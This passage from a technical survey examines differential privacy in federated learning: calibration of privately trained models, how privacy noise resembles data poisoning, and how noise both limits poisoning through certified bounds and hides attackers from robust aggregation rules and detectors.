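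Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible models. One of them, DP-SGLD, uses the resemblance between private training and Langevin dynamics to sample these models from the noisy training path. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DP-SGLD had lower accuracy and higher ECE than plain DP-SGD on all seven tasks. On MNLI, for example, its accuracy was 71.9% against 82.8%, and its ECE was 0.263 against 0.166. Zhang and colleagues used the settings its inventors recommended, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

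In *Privacy Preserving Bayesian Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Settings*, Makhija, Ghosh and Ho (2023) designed a federated method in which each client trains its own Bayesian network and shares only its outputs on 2,000 public examples, with noise added. With 50 CIFAR-10 images per label on each client, the method reached 60.4% accuracy, compared with 35.2% for federated averaging with privacy. They also report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.070 on CIFAR-10, but they give no other method's ECE and do not state whether the measured model was private. The privacy proof also has a gap. It assumes that one record can change a client's output on an example by a squared distance of at most 2, which is true of probabilities but not of the raw logits that clients are described as sending.

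Bayesian corrections may work better after training than during it. *FLAME* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models across clients, fits a Bayesian approximation to the finished model using only the training data. In one test it reached an ECE of 0.064, against 0.087 for the best competitor with temperature scaling. The test compared correction methods and did not measure the effect of privacy noise.

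Adjusting the clipping bound during training improves calibration only a little. In *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, the proposed method lowered the ECE on MNIST from 0.034 to 0.030 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a drop of about one standard deviation across the five runs.

### What recalibration leaves unrepaired

Berta and colleagues divide a model's loss into calibration error and refinement error, which comes from failing to tell the classes apart. No adjustment that uses only the model's probabilities can reduce refinement error. If noise has kept a model from learning the difference between two diseases, temperature scaling can lower its confidence but can't help it distinguish them.

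Rare examples gain the least from temperature scaling because private training reduces their accuracy the most, while a single temperature adjusts every example in the same way. Suppose a model gives every patient the same logit, 3.66, and is right for 80% of a common group, which makes up 95% of the data, and for 50% of a rare group. Overall accuracy is 78.5%, so the best temperature is about 2.83 and every patient gets a confidence of 78.5%. The ECE is now zero, yet the model is overconfident by 28.5 points on the rare group. *Local Calibration* (2021) describes the same limitation in the standard methods, which learn one transformation for all examples and target average error.

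Temperature scaling raises confidence in the true label for some rare examples. For one patient in the rare group, the true label's probability increases from 0.025 to 0.215. The wrong label still has a higher probability, and changing the temperature cannot reverse that order.

Adjusting the temperature would also do little to reduce false statements by private language models. In Ramesh and colleagues' word-pair experiment, noise spread probability onto word pairs that never occurred in the data. Lowering the temperature would sharpen the distribution again, but it would favour whichever word was most probable, even if noise had made it so.

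Another approach, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It too needs held-back data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* notes that the sets are larger when the model was trained privately, and larger still when noise also protects the held-back records. A doctor would still get a reliable list of possible diagnoses, but the list would be longer.

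## In what ways does privacy noise resemble poisoning?

Privacy noise and poisoning both lower accuracy, raise the loss and make clients' updates differ more from one another, so a server that screens updates for malicious clients can mistake one for the other. They differ in how much of their effect remains after the server averages many updates and in which classes lose accuracy. The table compares their usual symptoms. "Private training" here means that each client clips its update and adds noise before sending it, so the server receives individual noisy updates.

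| Symptom | Private training | Untargeted poisoning | Targeted poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Falls, steeply at small ε | Falls, in the worst case to chance | Falls a little |
| True-label confidence | Falls most on rare examples | Falls on most examples | Collapses on the victim class, or on inputs with the trigger |
| Top-label confidence | Usually too high, sometimes too flat | Depends on the attack | High for the attacker's label |
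| Loss | Rises, partly through confident errors | Rises and may diverge | Rises mainly on the victim class |
| Length of updates | Mostly noise, so it hardly shrinks during training | Whatever the attacker chooses | Larger than honest updates late in training |
| Spread of updates | Every client far from every other | Attackers far from the rest, or just inside their range | Attackers form a group of their own |
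| Classes that suffer | All, with small and varied classes worst | All | The one the attacker chose |

### Gaussian noise as an attack

Researchers who test defences often simulate a malicious client by having it send random noise. Palanciyan (2025), in *Privacy Robustness Trade-Off Analysis in Decentralised Federated learning*, describes two versions. In the plain Gaussian attack, the client discards its update and sends numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and a large variance. In the additive attack, it trains honestly and adds such noise to its update, as a client does under local differential privacy. With local privacy, however, the client first clips its update, the noise is scaled to the clipping bound, and every client adds noise.

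Palanciyan trained a small digit classifier on MNIST with 20 clients who exchanged messages with their neighbours, without a server. When two clients replaced their messages with Gaussian noise of variance 100, average test accuracy fell from 94.3% to 53.1%, even though each client screened its neighbours' messages for outliers. When two clients only added noise to honest updates, accuracy was still 93.5%. Palanciyan also tested privacy noise with a variance of up to 10,000, a hundred times that of the replacement noise, so the size of the noise is not enough to tell whether a client is attacking or protecting itself.

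### Similar losses of accuracy, different classes

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of harm in the same federated setup. In one condition, clients trained with privacy noise that shrank during training, and nobody attacked. In the other, there was no noise, but 10% of clients relabelled all their images of one class, the victim class, as another. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed and mistaken identifications, for the victim class and for the other classes. The ankle boots come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and the trucks and cats from CIFAR-10.

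| Attackers relabel the victim class as | Scored on | No noise, no attack | Privacy noise alone | Label flipping alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boot | Victim class | 97.0% | 95.8% | 44.9% |
| Ankle boot | Other classes | 88.4% | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| Truck | Victim class | 88.1% | 85.9% | 50.3% |
| Truck | Other classes | 72.6% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| Cat | Victim class | 78.4% | 74.8% | 40.3% |
| Cat | Other classes | 73.8% | 70.2% | 73.8% |

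If the ten classes are equally common, noise and label flipping lower the average of these scores by similar amounts. In the truck experiment, noise lowers it by 4.4 points and flipping by 3.7. In the cat experiment, noise lowers it by 3.6 points and flipping by 3.8. An engineer who saw only the average could not tell which had happened, but could tell from the scores by class, because noise lowered every class by a few points while flipping lowered one class by about 40 and left the rest unchanged.

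Per-class accuracy is less conclusive evidence of poisoning when some classes are rare. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private model lost 20 points on the digit 8 and hardly any on the digit 2 because 8s were rare in the training data, yet the pattern resembles a targeted attack. Wei and colleagues used datasets with equal numbers of images per class, so rarity cannot explain why accuracy collapsed on one of their victim classes.

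Like privacy noise, poisoning lowers accuracy more as its amount increases. In *How Much Noise is Enough*, Kathikar, Chard and Hudson (2026) trained a model with ten clients, some of which swapped three pairs of labels. Average accuracy was 89.5% with no attackers, 40% when half the clients attacked and 19% when all did.

Privacy noise also resembles poisoning in that its effect on the final model depends on when in training it is applied. When Wei and colleagues let attackers poison only the first 120 rounds of training on CIFAR-10, later honest rounds repaired the victim class. When the attackers poisoned only the last 60 of 200 rounds, the final model kept the damage. Watson and colleagues similarly found that in private training, the method used in the later phase determined the final loss. In both cases, later updates gradually override the effects of earlier ones, though Wei and colleagues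 found that the effects of poisoning could last 30 to 50 rounds after an attack stopped.

### Confidence and loss

No experiment appears to have measured confidence under both privacy noise and label flipping in one federated system. Their similar effects on confidence are inferred from separate studies, and most of the studies of private training used centralized data.

The earlier illustration with identical inputs suggests that indiscriminate label flipping and privacy noise both make a model less sure of the common label. There, 80% of the records carry label 1, and an ordinary model gives that label a probability of 0.80. If a tenth of the clients flip all their labels, the share of records with label 1 falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and so does the model's probability. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 on the logit lowered the average probability to about 0.76.

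Clipping had the opposite effect, raising the probability to 0.975. Attackers could do the same by flipping only minority records from label 0 to label 1, but to reach 0.975 they would have to flip seven-eighths of all the minority records in the system. By this measure, tight clipping reduces the minority's influence on the model more than most attackers could.

Attackers can also target a model's confidence. Wei and colleagues define the goal of targeted label flipping as making the model give the attacker's label with high confidence, so true-label confidence on the victim class must fall. *Maximizing Uncertainty for Federated learning via Bayesian Optimisation-based Model Poisoning* (2025) introduces an attack called Delphi, which instead aims to make the model uncertain. The malicious client alters the weights of its model's first hidden layer to bring the shared model's predictions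 as close as possible to a chosen uncertain distribution. The optimiser does this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A successful attack would make the shared model's predictions uncertain, like those of the private language models that Ramesh and colleagues studied.

Changes in loss are better documented than changes in confidence, but they are still hard to compare. Palanciyan recorded the loss with privacy noise alone and with two clients flipping labels. Without noise or attack, the final test loss was 51.8 at 94.3% accuracy, which is possible only if some models were almost certain of wrong answers. Label flipping without noise gave a lower loss, 40.0. When two clients reversed the sign of their updates, accuracy was higher (97.3%) and the loss was only 0.1. These losses are too erratic to show whether noise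 and poisoning raise the loss by similar amounts.

### What the updates look like

A server usually looks for malicious clients by comparing client updates, and noise changes what this comparison can find. Suppose each client runs one step of DP-SGD on 100 records with $C = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$. The noise on its average gradient has a standard deviation of 0.01 per parameter and, for a model with a million parameters, a length of about 10. Suppose also that all honest clients have the same true update, of length 1, and that a malicious client reverses it before adding noise as the honest clients do.

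| Distance between | Without noise | With noise of 0.01 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Two honest updates | 0 | 14.1 |
| An honest and a reversed update | 2 | 14.3 |

Without noise, the reversed update stands apart from a tight cluster of honest updates. Noise pushes all the updates far apart and leaves the reversed one only 1% farther from the others than they are from one another. This gap is systematic, because in a million dimensions the distance between two honest updates varies by only about 0.01, so a test built for this situation could still find the attacker. *Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?* (2025) reports that noise interferes less with identifying malicious clients as the network grows, probably for the same reason.

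Real clients are less uniform because their data differ. If two honest clients have perpendicular true updates, the updates they send lie 14.2 apart, halfway between the two figures in the table. Client-level privacy also needs far more noise. If each client adds noise of standard deviation 1 per parameter, honest updates lie about 1,414 apart, and this distance varies by about 1. Reversing an update adds only about 0.001, so comparing distances could not identify the attacker in one round.

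Privacy noise, like poisoning, also keeps updates from shrinking during training. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, but noise scaled to a fixed clipping bound does not, so the updates clients send stay about the same length. Wei and colleagues found that poisoned updates also stayed about the same size while honest ones shrank. A server that flagged updates for failing to shrink would therefore flag every client that adds noise.

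### Rules that replace the average

A Byzantine client may send the server anything, whether through malice or because of a fault. If the server takes a plain average of the clients' updates, a single such client can move it anywhere by sending a large enough update. The server can instead use one of several standard robust aggregation methods, which do not require it to know which clients are malicious.

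- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter, the middle value among the clients.
- The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values for each parameter and averages the others.
- Krum picks one update, the one whose nearest neighbours are closest to it.
- Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) looks for the most tightly packed group that leaves out as many updates as there may be attackers, and averages that group.

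In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent +1 and one attacker sent −10, so the average was −0.1. The median is +1.

All these rules rely on honest updates being more similar to one another than to hostile ones. Privacy noise can break that assumption, and an attacker can worsen the problem by leaving the noise out. Suppose the attacker in the table above sends the reversed update without noise. That update is about 10.2 from every honest update, while honest updates are 14.1 from each other. Krum would pick the attacker's update because it has the closest neighbours.

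The median fails in this situation as well. Suppose the honest update is 0.001 for every parameter, a tenth of the standard deviation of the noise, and ten of 100 clients send −0.001 without noise. If nobody added noise, the median would be 0.001, the correct value. With noise on the 90 honest updates, the ten hostile values pull the median down to about −0.0004 on average, so the model moves the wrong way. A plain average of the same updates would still be 0.0008, and it would do worse than the median only if the attackers sent larger negative values.

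### The variance-to-norm condition

Theorists have a test for when robust aggregation is safe. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, used it to study what happens when honest clients add privacy noise. The variance-to-norm condition requires honest gradients to scatter little compared with the length of the true gradient. With privacy noise included, it reads

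$$\frac{\sqrt{V + d\,s^2}}{\lVert g\rVert} \le k$$

where $V$ is the variance that comes from sampling a batch, $s$ is the standard deviation of the privacy noise per parameter, $d$ is the number of parameters and $\lVert g\rVert$ is the length of the true gradient. The constant $k$ depends on the aggregation rule, the number of clients $n$ and the number of attackers $f$. For MDA it is $(n-f)/(\sqrt 8\,f)$, one of the most generous values among known rules. If the condition holds, the rule's output points, on average, within a fixed angle of the true gradient, however the attackers behave.

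In the example with a million parameters and noise of 0.01 on each, the left side of the condition is at least 10, because the noise has length 10 and the gradient has length at most 1. If 10 of the 100 clients are attackers, $k$ is 3.2, so the condition fails. At this noise level, MDA could tolerate at most three attackers. With a batch of 1,000 records instead of 100, the noise would shrink to length 1 and, if $V$ is negligible, MDA could tolerate 26.

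Late in training, the condition fails for any batch size. As the model approaches a minimum, the true gradient shrinks towards zero while the privacy noise stays the same, so the ratio grows without limit. If the gradient in the example shrinks to length 0.1, the ratio is 100, and $k$ is just 35 even with one attacker among the 100 clients. A follow-up paper, *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), proves that once honest clients add any Gaussian noise, no aggregation rule can satisfy the condition throughout training. Ordinary sampling variance causes the same problem, but privacy noise remains however uniform the data are.

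The noise term also grows with the size of the model. Guerraoui and colleagues showed in their original paper that, for a fixed share of attackers, the batch size has to grow at least in proportion to $\sqrt d$. ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 examples per client. Even with batches that large, their formula for MDA implies that the rule could tolerate attackers making up at most about 1.8% of clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ per step.

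They also proved that, for loss functions that curve upward in every direction, the training error with noise grows in proportion to $d$, whichever resilient rule the server uses. They derived the lower bound using a rule that always returns an honest client's gradient, so the extra error comes from the privacy noise and not from an attack.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that violates it may still work. Guerraoui and colleagues tested this with a model of only 69 parameters that identifies phishing websites, using eleven clients and a server that ran MDA. In the runs with attacks, five of the clients were hostile. In one attack, called A Little Is Enough, every hostile client sends the honest average shifted by 1.5 standard deviations of the honest gradients, so the shift grows with the honest clients' noise.

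| Records per client in each step | Noise alone | Attack alone | Noise and attack together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training suffers | Not the limiting problem | Training suffers |
| 50 | Almost no effect | Reaches the lowest loss within 100 steps | MDA protects noticeably less |
| 500 | No effect | No effect | No effect |

At 50 records per step, clients could have either privacy or protection from attackers with almost no harm to the model, but not both. Having both took 500 records per step, while 10 were enough to train the model with neither. The model got worse gradually as noise increased.

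The follow-up relaxed the theory to match, requiring the variance-to-norm condition only where the true gradient is longer than some threshold $\eta$. Training then reaches a region where the gradient's length is about $\eta$, and may get no closer to the minimum. The squared threshold $\eta^2$ must be at least proportional to $d\ln(1/\delta)/(bm\varepsilon)$, where $b$ is the batch size and $m$ the number of records. Privacy noise creates a similar floor on the loss without attackers, but here the floor also depends on the attackers.

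The follow-up experiments covered a network with 79,510 parameters on Fashion-MNIST, 15 clients, two kinds of attack and four aggregation rules, in 2,295 runs, including some without attackers. Without noise or attackers, the network reached 84–85% accuracy. With noise alone, it came close to 80% at most batch sizes. With six attackers and the strongest privacy, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ per step, the A Little Is Enough attack kept accuracy well below 60% even with 1,500 records per step. In the demanding but workable settings, clients needed batches of at least 1,000 to do as well as private training without attackers did with about 50. Some runs did reasonably well even though they violated the relaxed condition too. Guerraoui and colleagues suggest that the condition is stricter than necessary and that known attacks are weaker than the worst case.

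### The privacy-robustness-utility trilemma

The 2021 results left open whether the conflict lay in the problem itself or in the criterion for a safe rule. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, judged the criterion too restrictive and dropped it. They asked how small the error of any algorithm can be if it protects each client's records from a curious server and also withstands $f$ malicious clients out of $n$, with $f$ less than half of $n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is at least

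$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of records per client and $G$ measures how much honest clients' gradients differ because of their data. The term with $d$ is the price of privacy alone and is there even if nobody attacks. The term with $G^2$ is the price of robustness alone. It arises because an honest client with unusual data looks like an attacker, so a server cannot exclude all attackers without sometimes excluding honest clients. The middle term exists only when a system demands both privacy and robustness, and it is the sense in which the two conflict.

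Dividing the middle term by the privacy term gives $f/d$. With ten attackers and a million parameters, the conflict adds a hundred-thousandth of the privacy error, which is negligible in practice. This result holds only for a good aggregation rule, so it need not contradict the 2021 papers, though it seems to. With the coordinate-wise median, the known upper bound on the middle term is larger by a factor of $d$, which makes it $f$ times the privacy term. Ten attackers could then multiply the error from privacy by ten.

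Allouah and colleagues reached the lower figure with a new rule, SMEA (smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging). It selects the group of updates that varies least in its most variable direction, whereas MDA uses overall distances. Privacy noise spreads over all directions, so its variance in any one is small. In the example with a million parameters and 90 honest clients, the noise has a total variance of 100 but only about 1.1 in its most variable direction. An attack strong enough to matter in one direction is therefore easier to detect there than in the total distance. A direct search takes a lot of computation, though, because there are about 17 trillion ways to leave out 10 of 100 clients.

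Allouah and colleagues proved the lower bound only for very strong privacy, with $\varepsilon$ below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 records each. The matching upper bound covers only loss functions that are smooth and curve upward everywhere, which excludes neural networks. The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on clients needing protection from the server itself. Earlier work showed that privacy and robustness help each other when clients trust the server and need protection only from people who see the finished model.

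### False alarms when nobody attacks

If privacy noise makes honest clients look malicious, a defence may exclude them. Palanciyan tested this in the network of 20 clients with no attackers. Each client compared its neighbours' messages with the median message and flagged neighbours whose messages deviated by more than a threshold based on the typical deviation. If a client flagged a neighbour in more than half of the recent checks, it treated that neighbour as malicious and ignored its messages. The false alarm rate is the share of links between honest clients on which this happened.

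The false alarm rate was low at small noise levels and rose rapidly as the noise grew. It was high at every noise level when clients hid their messages with pairwise random masks, a form of secure aggregation. Masked messages are meaningful only when added together, so a client learns nothing useful by checking each one separately.

The table gives Palanciyan's average accuracy and loss on test data after 50 rounds, with nobody attacking and with two clients flipping labels.

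| Variance of privacy noise | Accuracy, no attack | Loss, no attack | Accuracy, label flipping | Loss, label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.3% | 51.8 | 93.2% | 40.0 |
| 0.000001 | 94.8% | 53.9 | 93.6% | 51.8 |
| 0.0001 | 92.2% | 0.30 | 92.2% | 1.47 |
| 0.01 | 92.2% | 0.30 | 92.2% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 92.2% | 0.30 | 92.2% | 0.30 |

Oddly, raising the noise variance from 0.01 to 10,000 changed nothing, and the models still worked at the highest variance. The most likely explanation is that each client had flagged all its neighbours and was training alone. Training accuracy also reached 100% in these runs, as one would expect if each model had memorised its client's 3,000 or so images. Masked messages led to the same accuracy and loss as the heaviest noise.

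If this is right, the two clients flipping labels did no harm in the last two rows because the defence ignored every client's updates, including theirs. The false alarms reduced accuracy by about two points on an easy task, where 3,000 images are enough to train a good model. On a harder task, or with clients who each hold only a few labels, ending the cooperation would reduce accuracy much more, and the defence would cause the damage it was meant to prevent.

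### Averaging and aim

When the server averages the updates, independent noise from 100 clients shrinks tenfold because positive and negative draws partly cancel. Reversed updates don't cancel each other because they all push the same way. If ten of the 100 clients reverse their updates, the average step is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8 times what it should be. The table makes the same comparison for other numbers of clients, assuming that a tenth of them reverse an update of length 1 and every client adds noise of 0.01 to each of a million parameters.

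| Clients | Clients reversing their updates | Average step | Length of the noise in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Privacy noise adds variance to a training step, while poisoning adds bias. Recruiting more honest clients dilutes a fixed number of attackers, but it doesn't help if attackers join at the same rate. Attackers can also enlarge their reversed updates. If 90 honest clients each send +1 and 10 attackers each send −10, the average step is −0.1 unless the server clips the updates.

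Attackers can also push the model towards a particular error, such as reading 7s as 1s. Suppose ten of 100 clients each use their whole permitted length of 1 to do this. They move the average by 0.1 in that direction in every round. The averaged noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of only 0.001, because it spreads over a million directions. After 100 rounds, the attackers have moved the model by 10, while the noise has drifted by about 0.01. Under client-level privacy with a noise multiplier of 1, the noise would be 100 times larger and would have drifted by about 1, still a tenth of the attackers' total.

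Clipping resembles poisoning more than noise does. Like poisoning, it biases the average in a way that adding clients does not remove, and it harms some groups more than others. But clipping follows a fixed rule, shortening the updates that would change the model most, so an engineer can often predict from the data which classes will suffer, whereas an attacker can target any class, including the most common one.

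## Does the noise protect against real poisoning or hide it?

The noise does both, and which effect is stronger depends largely on who adds it. When a trusted server clips every update and adds the noise, client-level privacy limits how much a few malicious clients can change the model, whatever they send. When clients add the noise themselves, it hides malicious updates as well as honest ones, so the filters that servers use to catch attackers work less well. Some newer defences can work with noisy updates, but each relies on its own assumptions about whom to trust.

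### Why privacy limits poisoning

A differential privacy guarantee that covers replacing all of one client's data also covers replacing it with false data. Ignoring $\delta$, the replacement can make any result at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely. Suppose 2% of training runs would produce a model that misreads a certain image even without an attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, one malicious client can raise that share to at most 3.3%. Each further client multiplies the limit by $e^{\varepsilon}$ again, so it is 5.4% for two clients and 24% for five. With eight, the limit exceeds 100% and no longer restricts the attack.

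Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, used this property to certify individual predictions. A certificate is a proof that no attack by fewer than a given number of clients can change the model's answer on a given input. Private training is random, so they work with the model's expected confidence in each label, meaning the average over many possible training runs. Let $F_A$ be the expected confidence in the first choice and $F_B$ the expected confidence in the second. If $\delta$ is negligible, $k$ malicious clients can lower the first to no less than $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A$ and raise the second to no more than $e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. The first choice stays ahead as long as $e^{-k\varepsilon}F_A > e^{k\varepsilon}F_B$. With $\delta$ included, the answer is safe for every $k$ below

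$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the confidences are 0.90 and 0.05, and $\delta$ is negligible, then $K = \ln 18 \approx 2.89$, so the certificate covers two malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | Lowest possible confidence in the first choice | Highest possible confidence in the second choice |
|---|---|---|
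| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The proof holds however the clients attack, including with methods nobody has invented yet. The amount of protection it guarantees depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the model would need to be about nine million times as confident in its first choice as in its second to withstand a single malicious client.

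The formula underestimates the protection when the noise is Gaussian. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 corresponds to a $\mu$ of about 0.14. On a bell curve, a confidence of 0.90 lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and 0.05 lies 1.64 below it. Since $k$ clients can move each confidence by at most $k\mu$, the two cannot meet until $k$ exceeds ten. Both counts assume that $\varepsilon$ covers replacing a client. If it covers only adding or removing one, replacing honest data counts as two changes, so the formula's certificate shrinks from two clients to one and the Gaussian certificate from ten to five.

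Xie and colleagues also bounded how much attackers can reduce their own loss, which is low when the model does what they want. Again ignoring $\delta$, $k$ malicious clients cannot reduce this loss below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its value without an attack. Halving the loss takes at least two malicious clients at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and at least seven at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

### When more noise weakens the certificate

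More noise means a smaller $\varepsilon$, which raises $K$ if $F_A$ and $F_B$ stay the same. But noise also makes the model less accurate, which brings $F_A$ and $F_B$ closer together. The confidences in this table are invented to show the pattern.

| ε | Confidence in the first choice | Confidence in the second choice | K | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 1 |
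| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0 |

Xie and colleagues found such a peak in client-level privacy experiments on three tasks, each with two possible labels. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments had 200 clients, and the experiment on Twitter posts had 805.

| Task | Accuracy without privacy | ε that certified the most malicious clients | Accuracy at about that ε |
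|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1 | 99.7% | 0.63 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, aeroplane or bird | 81.9% | 0.15 | 64.4% |
| Twitter posts, positive or negative | 64.3% | 0.22 | 55% |

Guessing would be right about half the time. On MNIST, the best certificate covered about four malicious clients and lowered accuracy by two points. On the other two tasks, the model that could withstand the largest number of malicious clients was of little use, and the one for Twitter posts was hardly better than guessing. The certificates also covered fewer clients when the clients' data differed more, because the models were then less accurate. With all ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, the models needed a larger $\varepsilon$ to stay reasonably accurate, and a few malicious clients were enough to void the certificate.

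In the experiments, the bound on the attackers' loss always improved as $\varepsilon$ fell instead of peaking, probably because a model too noisy to predict well also fails to do what attackers want.

Estimating the expected confidences also increases the privacy loss. Xie and colleagues averaged the results of 1,000 training runs for each model, and every run used the private data again. By simple addition, 1,000 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.63$ give a total $\varepsilon$ of 630. With fewer runs, the averages are less certain and the certificate has to allow for more error. To be 99% sure of each bound, one has to subtract 0.048 from $F_A$ and add 0.048 to $F_B$ after 1,000 runs, or 0.15 after 100. In the example with confidences of 0.90 and 0.05, 1,000 runs still certify two clients, while 100 runs certify one. Developers normally train a model only once, and after a single run the allowance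 exceeds 1, so nothing can be certified. The certificate with the lowest total $\varepsilon$ they report, about 10, was for CIFAR-10 and used 70 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.145$. It covered up to about four malicious clients, but only with 80% confidence.

### Measured protection

Actual attacks usually do less damage than the worst case. Xie and colleagues tested this on a model that tells aeroplanes from birds, with malicious clients who planted a backdoor and made their updates 100 times as large. The last column gives the share of test images on which the theorem guaranteed a correct answer.

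| Malicious clients | Plain average | Median of the updates | Client-level privacy, ε = 0.77 | Guaranteed at ε = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 87.8% | 88.1% | – |
| 2 | 65.7% | 87.7% | 88.1% | 17.7% |
| 3 | 58.4% | 87.7% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 87.6% | 87.0% | 0% |

Private training resisted the attack almost completely, even with ten malicious clients, where the theorem gave no guarantee. A stricter privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 0.32$ raised the guaranteed share with two malicious clients to 48.5% and lowered accuracy without an attack to 85.2%. The gap between the guaranteed and measured figures means the tested attacks are far from the worst possible, the proof is loose, or both.

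The comparison makes private training look better than it is in two ways. Each private figure comes from averaging the predictions of 100 separately trained models, which brings the total privacy loss to about $\varepsilon = 77$ by simple addition. Averaging also tends to improve accuracy. In another experiment, single models at $\varepsilon = 0.76$ were 81.3% accurate on the same task without an attack, seven points below the averaged models.

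The second problem is that the test does not separate noise from clipping. In a plain average, an update made 100 times as large counts as much as 100 honest ones. Clipping cuts it back to the length of one honest update. The plain average in the test did not use clipping, so clipping may account for most of the difference in the table. The median, which uses no noise, did about as well as private training, except against an attack that computes its false updates by optimisation. With ten malicious clients, accuracy under that attack was 80.9% with the median and 85.3% with private training, though the private models again had the advantage of averaging.

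Sample-level privacy protects against fewer false records than client-level privacy. In Xie and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the sample-level guarantee covered at most about 12 poisoned images, while the client-level guarantee covered about four clients and all their data. The sample-level guarantee also holds only if malicious clients run DP-SGD as instructed and corrupt only their data, so it doesn't cover a client that writes its own update. Xie and colleagues leave open what happens when honest clients add noise locally and attackers do not.

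### How noise hides attackers

With local noise, nobody can make a malicious client clip its update. The server can clip the updates it receives, but the noise has already made the honest ones long. In the earlier example with a million parameters and sample-level noise, the true update had a length of at most 1, and the noise had a length of about 10. If the server sets its limit high enough to let honest updates through, an attacker can send a false update about ten times as long as the true one.

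Outlier filters do not solve this, because they have to find small differences between updates that are mostly noise. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when clients added their own noise, six existing filters for backdoors could no longer pick out the malicious updates, although the noise also weakened the poisoning.

*Can Differential Privacy Hinder Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning?*, published in August 2025, reached a more reassuring answer. It simulated ten clients with similar data, up to three of them malicious, who either flipped labels or reversed the sign of their model's weights. The clients classified MNIST digits or looked for anomalies in two network traffic datasets, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and CIC-IoT-2023. After every round, one detector tested the shared model on a secret dataset held by the server and raised an alarm if the error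 rate jumped. With noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and attackers flipping labels, the detector correctly identified whether a round was attacked 96.5% of the time on MNIST, 98.5% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 87.5% on CIC-IoT-2023. Its accuracy was the same or slightly higher when attackers reversed signs.

This detector checks the shared model for damage, so it can work even if the server cannot tell the clients' updates apart. It needs a baseline for how well a noisy model performs without an attack, because the noise does damage too. The table gives accuracy in percent.

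| Data | No noise, no attack | Noise only | Noise and flipped labels | Noise and reversed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.1 | 91.8 | 85.5 | 69.8 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 98.6 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 63.2 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 85.9 | 72.6 | 68.9 | 38.7 |

On both sets of network data, the noise reduced accuracy by more than the additional drop caused by the flipped labels. A server that compared the model with a noise-free one would raise an alarm in every round. The detector avoids these constant alarms by assuming that training starts from a sound model and that the clients' data do not change. These assumptions are realistic for fine-tuning but not for training from scratch.

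Stronger noise also reduced the difference in error rate between attacked and honest training, which detection relies on. As $\varepsilon$ fell from 10 to 0.1, this difference shrank by 33% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and 41% on CIC-IoT-2023. Identifying the attackers became even harder. To identify them, the server measures how far each client's update is from the average, sorts the clients into two groups by distance, and treats the smaller group as malicious. The difference in distance between malicious and honest clients shrank by 48% on the first dataset and 81% on the second. The 100 repeated tests of how often the server identified the right clients used the least noise, so they do not show how reliable identification is at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Identification also barely worked when only 5% of a malicious client's data was false, even with just one such client.

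The paper's argument that noise matters less in larger networks is weaker than it looks. The server divides each distance by the number of parameters, which shrinks the real differences between clients along with the noise. Suppose the noise is 0.01 per parameter and a malicious update differs from an honest one by a length of 2. With 10,000 parameters, the noise has length 1, half the real difference. With a million parameters, it has length 10, five times the real difference. If the real difference also grows with the size of the network, the ratio may stay the same or improve, but that has to be tested by experiment because the formula doesn't settle it.

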